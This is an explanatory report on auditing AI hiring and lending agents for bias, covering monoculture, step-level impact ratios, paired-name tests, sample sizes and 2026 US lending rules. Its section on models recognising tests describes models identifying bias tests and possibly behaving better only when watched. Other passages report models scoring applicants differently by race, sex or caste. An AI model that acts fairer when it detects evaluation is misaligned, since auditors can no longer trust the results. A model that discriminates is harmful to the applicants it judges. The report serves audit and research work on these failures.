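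An applicant played the games once, and pymetrics reused the results for any other position that person applied to in the next 330 days. This reuse probably explains the pattern, because different models that gave similar weight to the same results would tend to reach the same answer. In 42 cases, positions at different companies used the same model, so a person who applied to both would get the same outcome.

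Applying more widely would have helped applicants avoid being rejected everywhere. The researchers had 495 models evaluate 939 applicants, and at least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. But nobody applies for every position, and when the researchers limited each person to positions sought by people with overlapping applications, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

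In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that firms sharing a hiring algorithm is as harmful as it sounds. They argue that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs, not on how many algorithms choose among the candidates. Suppose two firms with one vacancy each use the same algorithm, which ranks Ana first, Ben second and Cleo third. One firm hires Ana. The other then hires Ben, although the same algorithm ranked him too low to get the first job, and Cleo is left out. If the firms used different algorithms, someone else might be left out, but one person would still have no job.

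They also deny that a shared algorithm is more likely than a collection of different ones to shut out a whole racial group. A shared algorithm will do so if it ranks that group at the bottom, but different algorithms can leave the same group jobless even if none of them ranks it last, because each firm may prefer someone else. Which arrangement is worse depends on how biased the available algorithms are. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when one algorithm determines the outcomes.

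This is a good answer to the claim that shared software creates unemployment, but it is less reassuring about mistakes. If the shared algorithm undervalues Cleo because it misreads her career, every firm repeats the error, while a different algorithm might have judged her correctly. Hedden and Raghavan partly concede this by accepting that several independent algorithms can together identify good candidates better than one algorithm of the same quality. They suggest that a single system could combine the judgments of many algorithms, but are unsure whether that is practical. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they cannot say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

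The advantage in detecting bias also requires someone to examine the vendor's records across employers. New York's pooled audits already combine those records, but they count every application as a separate person. An auditor with the vendor's data could link each person's applications, count the people who were rejected every time, and compare that number with the baseline.

That check would be worth running on hiring agents, even when they come from different vendors. Bommasani and colleagues note that models with the same base model or training data can make correlated decisions. Two vendors that rent the same language model might therefore reject the same people. But an agent may judge the same application differently on another run, which could weaken the correlation. To repeat the researchers' experiment of sending every applicant to every employer, an auditor would have to run each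 agent several times per applicant and record how often each person passes.

### Counting an agent's steps

Selection rates can be calculated for a language model agent the same way as for a formula or a recruiter, because the calculation needs only a list of applicants, their groups and the results. But an agent makes many choices before it produces a result, and a disparity in one of them can be almost invisible in the final rates.

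In the supermarket example, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 400 applications from each group leave something unclear. The agent has to decide which of these applicants to question before it ranks everyone.

| Step | Men | Women | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about an unclear point | 300 of 400 (75%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.67 (women) |
| The applicant reaches the top 200 | 106 of 1,000 (10.6%) | 94 of 1,000 (9.4%) | 0.89 (women) |
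| The recruiter hires the applicant | 21 of 106 (19.8%) | 19 of 94 (20.2%) | 0.98 (men) |

An ordinary bias audit would look at the middle row. The ratio is above 0.8 and z is only 0.9, so the agent passes comfortably. In the top row, the ratio is 0.67 and z is 7.3. A gap that large between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the auditor should find out why the agent gives men more opportunities to clarify their applications.

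The logs would also make it possible to measure how the missing questions affected the outcome. Suppose that 70 of the 600 men and 70 of the 600 women with clear applications reach the top 200. Among applicants whom the agent questioned, 12% reach it, which is 36 men and 24 women. Nobody with an unresolved gap does. The difference between 106 men and 94 women then comes entirely from how often the agent questioned each group. If it had asked women as often as men, each group could have expected about 100 places.

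The effect on the final ratio is small here because most applications were clear. With a vaguer form, the same behavior would affect many more people. An auditor who measures only the final ranking could therefore approve an agent that fails when the employer changes the form.

To calculate a ratio for a step, the auditor has to count only the people that step could apply to. For example, the agent can ask for clarification only when an application is unclear. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 200 of the women and 400 of the men submit unclear applications. If the agent questions 150 of those women and 300 of those men, the rate is 75% for both. Dividing by all the applicants in each group instead would give 15% for women and 30% for men, a ratio of 0.5, and would make an even-handed agent look biased.

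Several other steps are worth counting in the same way:

| What to count | Out of |
|---|---|
| Questions that the applicant answered before the agent moved on | All questions the agent asked that group |
| Searches or database checks that worked | All those the agent attempted for that group |
| Summaries that mention a required qualification | Applications that contain it, in a sample that a person has checked |
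| Applicants who reach the recruiter | All applicants for the job |

The agent's log should provide the first two counts automatically. For the third, a person has to read the applications, because the agent's own record of the qualifications it found would omit the ones it missed.

A hiring process can fail the four-fifths rule even when each stage passes it. When applicants must pass one stage to reach the next, a group's overall selection rate is the product of its rates at each stage. If the same group has the highest rate at every stage, the impact ratios multiply as well. Two stages with a ratio of 0.85 each pass the rule, but their combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, which is below the 0.8 threshold. This is a strong reason to follow Gerchick and colleagues' recommendation to audit tools as part of the full hiring process, including the other tools and the people involved. The auditor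 should therefore report the ratio from application to job offer as well as the ratio for each stage.

More steps also mean more tests, and so more false alarms. An auditor who examines six steps for 50 positions and seven racial groups has about 2,000 ratios to interpret. A correction like the one Bommasani and colleagues used is essential, and deciding in advance which steps matter most also helps. Pooling works even less well for agents than for older tools, because two customers of one vendor may give their agents different instructions and thresholds. If an auditor has to combine records to get enough applicants, it is safer to combine those from the same job and configuration over a longer period.

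None of these ratios shows whether the applicants were equally qualified. The women's unclear points may have concerned minor details that were not worth a question. The auditor can partly check this by comparing people with the same kind of gap. A controlled test, which changes only one detail such as the applicant's name, can go further.

The auditor must also know whether a step helps or harms the person. Gerchick and colleagues left two tools out of their analysis of impact ratios because being "selected" by them was unfavorable. One of them detected plagiarism. An agent's question can help the supermarket's applicants repair a weak application, but a request for another medical letter may leave someone claiming a disability benefit without money for weeks. If a benefits agent asks 30% of one group for extra documents and 20% of another, the group with the higher rate is worse off. The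 auditor should then compare the shares whom the agent did *not* ask, 70% and 80%, which gives a ratio of 0.88 and seems to pass. But the agent asks the first group for documents 50% more often than the second, so the auditor should report both rates and not rely on the ratio alone.

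## Testing the agent with controlled cases

A controlled test can show whether the supermarket's agent questions men more often because of their sex or because of what their applications contain. The auditor gives the agent the same application twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and compares what it does. Because the auditor supplies the cases, the method also works when the deployer has never recorded anyone's race, when a group is too small to measure, or before the agent goes live.

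Economists developed the method to study human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* A later experiment on 108 large companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. The employers in both experiments did not know the applicants were invented.

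Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, proposed using the same method to audit language models, because regulations gave auditors little guidance. They had several models assess applications for teaching jobs in a large school district and found moderate differences in the assessments by race and sex.

### Running a test

A controlled test of an agent has seven steps:

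1. Write down in advance which groups, jobs and steps of the agent's work to compare, and how small a gap matters.
2. Collect base cases, preferably real applications without identifying details. Include many near the cut-off, because an outstanding or hopeless applicant will get the same answer under any name.
3. Make versions of each case that differ in one signal. Use several names per group so that one unusual name can't determine the result, and test other signals, such as a college or a club, separately.
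4. Run each version in a fresh session on a test copy with the live agent's configuration. An agent with a memory might otherwise notice that it has already read the same résumé.
5. Run some identical versions repeatedly to measure how often the agent changes its answer for no reason.
6. Compare the versions of each case with one another, and correct for the number of comparisons.
7. Plant a known bias in the results and check that the analysis finds it. Also compare names from the same group, which should show no gap.

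*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) shows why such checks matter. When Vohra and Ravikiran added differences of 0.50 rank positions to a model's rankings, their analysis recovered 0.48. It could not reliably distinguish added differences of 0.10 from zero, so the test might also miss real differences of that size. They also caught a mistake in one of their side experiments. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but the two groups had different applications. The difference fell to 0.01 when they compared the same applications.

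### What the hiring experiments found

Gao and colleagues asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one.

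The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, produced a yes answer 2.12 percentage points more often for white names. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

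Only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers reveal a gap. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 of these. In 953 of them only the white candidate got a yes, and in 443 only the Black candidate did. McNemar's test measures how surprising such an uneven split would be if names made no difference:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a serious explanation here.

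Gao and colleagues suspect that companies changed how they train models to behave, but they did not test this, and they included only one model from the older generation. Their results are still a good reason not to assume that a finding about one model applies to the next. Within OpenAI's series, GPT-4o-mini favored Black names by 0.61 points, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap.

These models saw little more than a short profile and a job posting. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details that a real employer might include. They used real résumés from the IT sector and always instructed the models to avoid bias. With simple prompts, gaps by race and gender were close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one model,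 Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in three leading commercial models of the time. These figures are averages over four versions of the anti-bias instruction. The largest average was 12 points, and the gap reached 15 with individual versions. All of these gaps favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

The gaps were also unpredictable. They disappeared when the commercial models had to reason before answering, but returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. An auditor therefore has to test the employer's actual instructions rather than rely on a vendor's test of a simpler prompt. However, the experiment left out detailed job descriptions, which a live agent would normally have.

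In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure bias in agents that act rather than answer questions. They collected 7,909 decisions from four models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using names that signalled six combinations of race and sex. Depending on the condition, the model decided directly, reasoned first, simulated a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or had the option to request more information. But each decision was a single call to the model. No tools ran, and a model that requested information did not receive any. The experiment therefore tests how models respond to agent-like instructions more than how agents behave.

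The researchers analysed 34 combinations of model, domain and condition, and found significant differences in four hiring combinations and none in lending or triage. Names typical of white men scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The gap did not grow steadily as the instructions became more agent-like.

The option to request information resembles the supermarket agent's questions to applicants. In hiring, the main model requested more information for 8% to 17% of cases, depending on the name group, and chance could explain the differences. But with only 60 observations per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

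Averages can also hide large differences in individual cases. Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes with other surnames, and found no significant overall effect. But after they removed two qualifications from an IT résumé, one model scored it 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. The researchers found these examples by searching the results afterwards, so some may be random variation. An auditor who finds such a pair should rerun it many times. If the difference persists, the agent may be treating that applicant unfairly even though the averages are equal.

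### Lending

In an early lending study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took real US mortgage applications, varied the stated race and credit score, and asked eight models for recommendations. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than an otherwise identical white applicant to have the same chance of approval. With the main model, GPT-4 Turbo, the gap in approval rates was 8.5 percentage points at an average credit score and 13.3 at a low one. They also found disparities when only a name or city signalled race.

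Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. However, Karvonen and Marks later found that similar instructions failed in hiring once the prompt became more realistic. A lender should therefore test the instruction in the agent's full configuration before relying on it as a safeguard.

More detail seems to have reduced racial gaps in another lending experiment. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), a simple prompt led to different interest rates by race in as many as 51% of cases, while a prompt with fuller financial information generally produced smaller and less frequent gaps. This does not necessarily contradict the hiring result. A loan-to-value ratio gives the model relevant information about the loan, so the model may rely less on race, whereas a description of the employer's culture adds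 nothing about the candidate. Neither experiment tested that explanation directly.

Newer experiments have mostly found no gap. In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. The model treated the two groups equally, but its internal activity still distinguished strongly between them. A model can therefore encode race internally even when its decisions are equal, and an auditor can't assume that they will stay equal under different instructions.

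Two studies, one by Morla and colleagues and one by Vohra and Ravikiran, also found no significant effect in lending, but both used the same 12 invented credit files. Since Bowen and colleagues found the largest gaps among riskier loans, a lender should test many more high-risk applicants before concluding that the problem has gone away.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask for an answer. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, had nine models compare résumés that differed only in a passage about community activities and interests. When the models had to choose one of each pair, minority candidates' selection rate appeared to be 0.39 times that of Anglo-Australian candidates, which a regulator might see as severe adverse impact. When the models could declare a tie, the apparent disadvantage vanished, and seven of the nine called at least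 94% of pairs a tie. When forced to choose between equal résumés, the models had mostly picked whichever came first.

The effect of order differs between experiments, so an auditor cannot correct for it with a standard adjustment. Vohra and Ravikiran also found a small advantage for the candidate listed first, but the models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The safest approach is to show every pair in both orders, or to avoid side-by-side comparisons if the live agent judges applicants one at a time.

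Sample size explains other differences. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in 40,726 requests, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. One of the five was the Qwen3.5 model that, according to Gao and colleagues, favors Black names by 1.04 points. Both results can be right, because a one-point gap in one model changes the average of five models by only 0.2 points, too little for the pooled yes-or-no comparison to detect reliably. An auditor should report each model separately, since an employer uses a particular model rather than an average of several.

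Results also conflict because some tests use invented applicants and others use real ones. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared general language models with a specialised hiring model on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. The lowest impact ratio by race was 0.957 for the specialised model and between 0.640 and 0.809 for the language models. The specialised model also predicted more accurately which candidates had succeeded. All four researchers work for Eightfold, which makes that model, so they had an interest in this result.

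This comparison measures outcomes and is not a controlled test. The candidates had different qualifications, so the ratios don't show whether the language models misjudged anyone. The lowest ratio is also not always between the groups that name experiments compare. GPT-4o's lowest ratio was 0.774, for Native American candidates relative to Asian candidates. It selected 65.9% of Black candidates and 68.5% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.96. A model can therefore pass a test that compares Black and white names and still produce unequal outcomes among real applicants.

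Asking a model for its opinions adds little to this evidence. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models preferred statements favoring female managers and older workers. Such findings may help an auditor choose what to test, but the auditor still has to observe decisions about applicants.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the supermarket's agent advances about half of the test applicants, and the auditor wants to detect a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real gap. If each group has its own independent cases, the number needed per group is:

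n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

n = 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,570

Here p is the selection rate, 0.5, and d is the gap, 0.05. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen risks of a false alarm and a missed gap. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many cases, or about 6,270 per group.

The number of cases grows quickly with more jobs and groups. Testing ten types of job and eight combinations of race and sex would take 80 × 1,570 = 125,600 cases. Comparing seven groups with the eighth in each job also means running 70 tests. A strict correction divides the 5% risk of a false alarm by 70, which raises the requirement to about 3,570 cases per group in each job, or roughly 286,000 altogether.

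Pairing reduces these numbers because the two versions of an application share everything except the name. The formula stays almost the same, but the share of pairs with different decisions replaces 2p(1 − p):

pairs needed ≈ 7.84 × share of pairs with different decisions ÷ d²

| Share of pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|
| 5.8%, as for GPT-3.5-turbo | 182 |
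| 10% | 314 |
| 20% | 627 |
| 30% | 941 |
| 50%, as if the cases were unrelated | 1,568 |

If 10% of pairs get different decisions, the auditor needs 314 pairs instead of 1,570 independent cases per group, a reduction of 80%. The same reduction would cut the large test from 286,000 runs to about 57,000. Smaller gaps still require many pairs. If 3% of pairs get different decisions, detecting a half-point gap takes about 9,400 pairs, which helps explain why Gao and colleagues used so many.

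Computing costs are manageable for a simple model. Anzenberg and colleagues paid around $10 per 1,000 assessments for several of the models they tested, so 57,000 assessments would cost about $570. Testing an agent that calls its model 20 times per applicant might cost $11,000. Preparing the applications could be harder, because the large test would require more than 7,000 realistic base cases.

Pairing reduces the number of cases an auditor needs, but by less when the agent's answers vary at random. Suppose that running an identical application twice gives different decisions 20% of the time. Pairs with different names will then disagree at least about that often, even if the agent ignores names, so the auditor needs about 627 pairs instead of 314. Running each version four times and averaging the results reduces this noise to a quarter. About 157 pairs are then enough, but they take 1,256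 runs, about as many as 627 pairs with one run each. Repetition therefore reduces the number of cases the auditor must prepare, but not the number of runs. If names matter only for certain kinds of applicant, the smaller set of cases may also not include them.

Random variation can also look like bias if the auditor uses the wrong baseline. Morla and colleagues found this mistake in an earlier draft of their own work, where they had compared the difference between the highest and lowest scores for six names with the difference between two runs of the same case. The ratio was about 2.4, which they interpreted as substantial bias. But even when the name has no effect, the range of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the difference between two. The right baseline for six names is the range of six runs of the same case.

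### What the test cases leave out

*What's in a Name?* (2024), an early test of this kind on language models, recommends such audits as a cheap routine check before release but warns that they are not a comprehensive test for bias. One reason is that a name is a poor proxy for group membership. Morla and colleagues checked how the names they used were perceived and found that those signalling race also signalled social class, so a gap in results may be a reaction to either. Names also reveal little about disability and only a limited amount about age.

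Models can infer a candidate's background even when names are removed. Chen and Xiao held the name and language details constant, and the models still identified the intended ethnic background from descriptions of activities and interests 76% of the time. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. In their experiment, this ability did not lead to a measurable difference in hiring scores. But when Karvonen and Marks added college affiliations to anonymous résumés, the models favored candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college can also signal prestige or region, so, like a name, it does not signal race alone.

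Some attributes can't be changed without changing the merits of the case. A benefits auditor can submit the same disability claim under different names, but cannot swap one disability for another and expect the same decision. Experienced caseworkers would have to judge whether claims for the two disabilities deserve equal treatment.

Invented cases can also be too easy. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, most models shortlisted every candidate, so their decisions showed no differences. Real applications contain career breaks, spelling mistakes and unusual job titles. Fictitious applicants also have no online history for an agent to search. An auditor can partly solve these problems by copying real applications and supplying fixed search results, but should also test the live search tool, which may return different information for different names.

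An auditor cannot test every route through a long task. If an agent makes ten choices with three options each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes for one applicant. The auditor can instead stop the agent just before an important choice, change only the name and rerun that step. For the supermarket, the auditor would give the agent the same unclear application under different names and count how often it asks a question. A smaller number of complete runs can then show whether differences in separate steps combine.

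*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) supports testing the intermediate steps. In its simulated credit process with several agents, signals of lower educational prestige reduced approval rates by only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points but consistently lowered applicants' scores. With a stricter approval threshold, the same difference in scores might lead to many more refusals.

Testing a chat-based agent also requires someone to play the applicant. A language model could do this cheaply, but it might change its answers to match a stereotype. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas of different races, sexes and political views and found 506 everyday situations in which the agents' choices differed by group. For example, agents with Native American and Pacific Islander personas were less likely to use formal channels such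 as online forms.

The researchers searched for such situations and discarded those with small differences, so 506 does not show how common the problem is. These agents were also making choices as the personas, not judging applicants. Still, the finding is a good reason to give the simulated applicant fixed facts and answers and not tell it which group it represents. Otherwise the two versions of a candidate might give the hiring agent different evidence, and the test would no longer isolate the agent's reaction to the name.

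Human reviewers may not notice stereotypes that match their own expectations. When Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people which cases most deserved investigation, some participants accepted such stereotypes. An auditor should compare the simulated applicants' answers systematically instead of judging whether a conversation seems natural.

### When the model recognises a test

A language model may detect that it is in a bias test, whereas employers in the early résumé experiments had little chance of doing so. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests were for. When four candidates' applications were identical except for names signalling different races, the models always chose a fairness test from a list of possible purposes. When they answered in their own words about comparable sets of applications, they identified a bias test 89%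 of the time.

The researchers also disguised the test by mixing the names with applications of varying quality. When the models then described the purpose in their own words, only 2% of their answers mentioned a bias test. When they chose from a list of possible purposes, they picked a fairness test 70% of the time, but they also picked it 74% of the time for disguised sets with no racial contrast, so the list had probably suggested the answer. These results show what a model can work out when asked about a request afterwards, which may differ from what affected its original decision.

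It is less clear whether recognition makes models behave more fairly. The models in this experiment always ranked otherwise identical candidates as equal, including when only a hobby or neighborhood differed, so the ties may simply have been the correct answer. The disguised rankings showed no significant racial gap either. But Lukk's earlier experiment on charitable aid, which Vohra and Ravikiran set out to check, found gaps several times larger when the test was disguised.

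Until researchers resolve this, an auditor should give more weight to a failure than to a pass. An agent that treats names differently in an obvious test has a problem the deployer needs to investigate. But a passing agent may have behaved well only because the cases looked artificial, and even a disguised test covers only the situations the auditor included.

The auditor can make a pass more convincing by submitting cases one at a time, among ordinary applications, and spacing out the versions of each case. The cases should arrive through the same form as real applications and vary in quality as real ones do. In a live system, the deployer must also remove the test applicants before the agent fills the top 200 places, or a fictitious candidate could keep a real person from getting a job. If the live records then show a gap that the controlled test did not find, the auditor should check the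 agent's logs for signals and steps that the test cases did not cover.

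## Checking validation and stated reasons in lending

A controlled test can show that a lending agent treats two groups differently, but not why the lender rejected a particular applicant. US lenders have had to give rejected applicants reasons since the 1970s. Supervisors have also expected banks to validate their models and to test whether those models disadvantage protected groups. In 2026 federal regulators weakened the duties to validate and test but left the duty to give reasons in place.

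### The law in late 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit scorecard but not a language model agent that makes the same decision.

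Even where the guidance applies, banks that ignore it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the regulators planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

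The American Banker commentary *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports removing rules written for conventional statistical models but objects that the regulators put nothing in their place. The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers ordinary systems, including those that make credit decisions.

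In its supervisory framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that a bank's controls should depend on how much harm a system could do and how much it may do alone. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no enforceable standards. A bank "may" document which data an agent can reach and when a person must review its work, but it doesn't have to.

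Examiners nevertheless now ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). It is less clear what happens when a bank answers poorly. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

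The second change concerns disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral policy can be discriminatory if it hurts one group disproportionately without adequate justification. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing this theory from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the rule's effective date as 21 July.

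About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases its case on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under employment and housing law, it relied on phrases about effects, such as "otherwise make unavailable", that the Act lacks. Opponents replied that the Court had used "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact shortly before Congress passed the Act, and that a 1976 Senate report said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The bureau answered that a committee report cannot supply words missing from the statute.

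The bureau also feared that lenders would avoid useful policies, or take race into account, to protect themselves from claims. Opponents argued that intent is hard to prove, especially when an AI model makes the decision. That objection is strong for a language model agent, because a lender can deploy a biased one without intending the bias or knowing about it. But it concerns what the law should be, and courts will have to decide what the 1974 Act means.

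*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a suit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed on 29 October against the CFPB's fair lending rule. It is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and disparate impact claims are still possible over mortgages, under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws.

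| Duty | Conventional scoring model | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the model | Federal guidance, not enforceable | Outside that guidance; the OCC's framework for examiners is not enforceable either |
| Test for unequal effects | No longer under Regulation B; still relevant to mortgages and under some state laws | The same |
| Give reasons for a refusal | Required by Regulation B | Required by Regulation B |

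### Validating a lending model

Validation under the new guidance has the same three parts as in 2011. The validator first examines the model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, data and assumptions. For a scorecard, that includes asking why each factor should predict repayment. The Federal Reserve accepts that theory may be of little use for some models and suggests comparing those models with others or measuring what influences their output.

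The second part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. If a scorecard predicts that 5% of 2,000 new borrowers will default, the lender should expect about 100 defaults, give or take 20. If 150 people default, the validator has to find out whether the model is wrong or the economy has changed. The test has a large gap, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model can therefore perform very well on approved loans even if it wrongly rejects good borrowers.

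Ongoing monitoring then checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

The validators usually work for the bank, which New York's hiring law would not allow. Bank regulators rely instead on "effective challenge", which requires validators to have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. Internal auditors may then check whether the validators did their job. This arrangement gives validators far better access than New York's outside auditors, but they depend on the same employer as the people whose work they review.

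A bank that buys a model still needs to validate it. Under the guidance, the bank should understand the model's design and analyse its results even if the vendor withholds the code and data. This will be difficult for a lender that rents a general language model, because it can't explain why each of billions of parameters should predict repayment. An assessment of soundness therefore has to concentrate on the agent's instructions, sources and permissions.

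Outcomes analysis requires a prediction to check. An agent that writes "decline: income appears unstable" has not predicted anything measurable. The lender could require the agent to estimate each applicant's chance of default before recommending a decision, and then compare those estimates with repayments. The lender should also have the agent estimate the same applicant's risk several times. If the estimates range from 4% to 15%, they are too inconsistent to use with a cut-off of 8%, even if their average is accurate.

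According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, examiners may consider adjusting the scope and frequency of validation for systems that give different answers to the same input or rely on a model that an outside company keeps updating. Defaults take months or years to appear, so by the time the bank gets its first good outcomes analysis, it may have already replaced the version of the agent that was analyzed.

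### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A model can predict defaults well and still reject applicants from one group much more often than necessary. Before July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B allowed a lender to defend a policy with unequal effects if the policy met a legitimate business need and the lender could not reasonably meet that need as well by means "less disparate" in their impact. Lenders therefore had a reason to look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that predicts defaults as well but has a smaller gap in rejection rates between groups.

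Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants their race, so analysts begin the search by estimating it from surname and address. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 0.3 × 4 to 0.7 × 1, or 1.2 to 0.7, which is a probability of 63%. Such estimates are often wrong about individuals but can be useful for comparing large groups.

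The analyst then builds many versions of the model. Some leave out a factor, some replace one, and others are trained to reduce the gap as well as to predict default. The analyst runs the same test on each version, with data that wasn't used to build it. These invented results show why the final choice can be contentious.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio | Estimated default rate |
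|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 35% | 0.70 | 5.0% |
| A | 50% | 39% | 0.78 | 5.0% |
| B | 50% | 43% | 0.86 | 5.2% |
| C | 50% | 47% | 0.94 | 6.5% |

A lender would struggle to justify keeping the current model when A is available. It has a good argument against C, which is much worse at predicting default. B is harder to judge. If the test used 10,000 approved loans, the margin of error around a default rate of 5% is about 0.4 percentage points, so the data can't clearly distinguish B from the current model. But the lender may reply that 0.2 points is still its best estimate of the difference, which would mean another $2 million in default on $1 billion of loans.

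The outside monitoring of Upstart ended in a dispute of this kind. Upstart supplies banks with a lending model that considers applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this could make loans more expensive for graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine the model and publish its findings.

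For its reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, Relman Colfax estimated applicants' race from their names and addresses, compared outcomes across groups, checked whether any input was a close proxy for race, and searched for alternative models. It found a meaningful gap in approvals for Black applicants but no input that was a close proxy, so removing one suspicious input would not have been enough. The final report, from March 2024, records that Relman Colfax and Upstart could not agree on how much predictive performance an alternative model could lose and still be a viable replacement.

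Better statistics would narrow this disagreement but could not end it, because someone still has to decide how much extra loss to accept for a fairer model. The old Regulation B set no numerical limit. A lender can at least set its own before seeing the results, which prevents it from tailoring the limit to exclude every alternative.

CFPB examiners pushed lenders further than Upstart's monitor could. *Supervisory Highlights: Advanced Technologies Special Edition* (January 2025) describes examinations of lenders whose credit scoring models produced worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. The examiners searched for alternatives themselves, using openly available software, and found models that appeared to reduce the gaps while predicting about as well. They told the lenders to search for such models and adopt suitable ones. Some of the lenders' models used more than a thousand inputs,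 too many for a person to find these alternatives by reading through the list.

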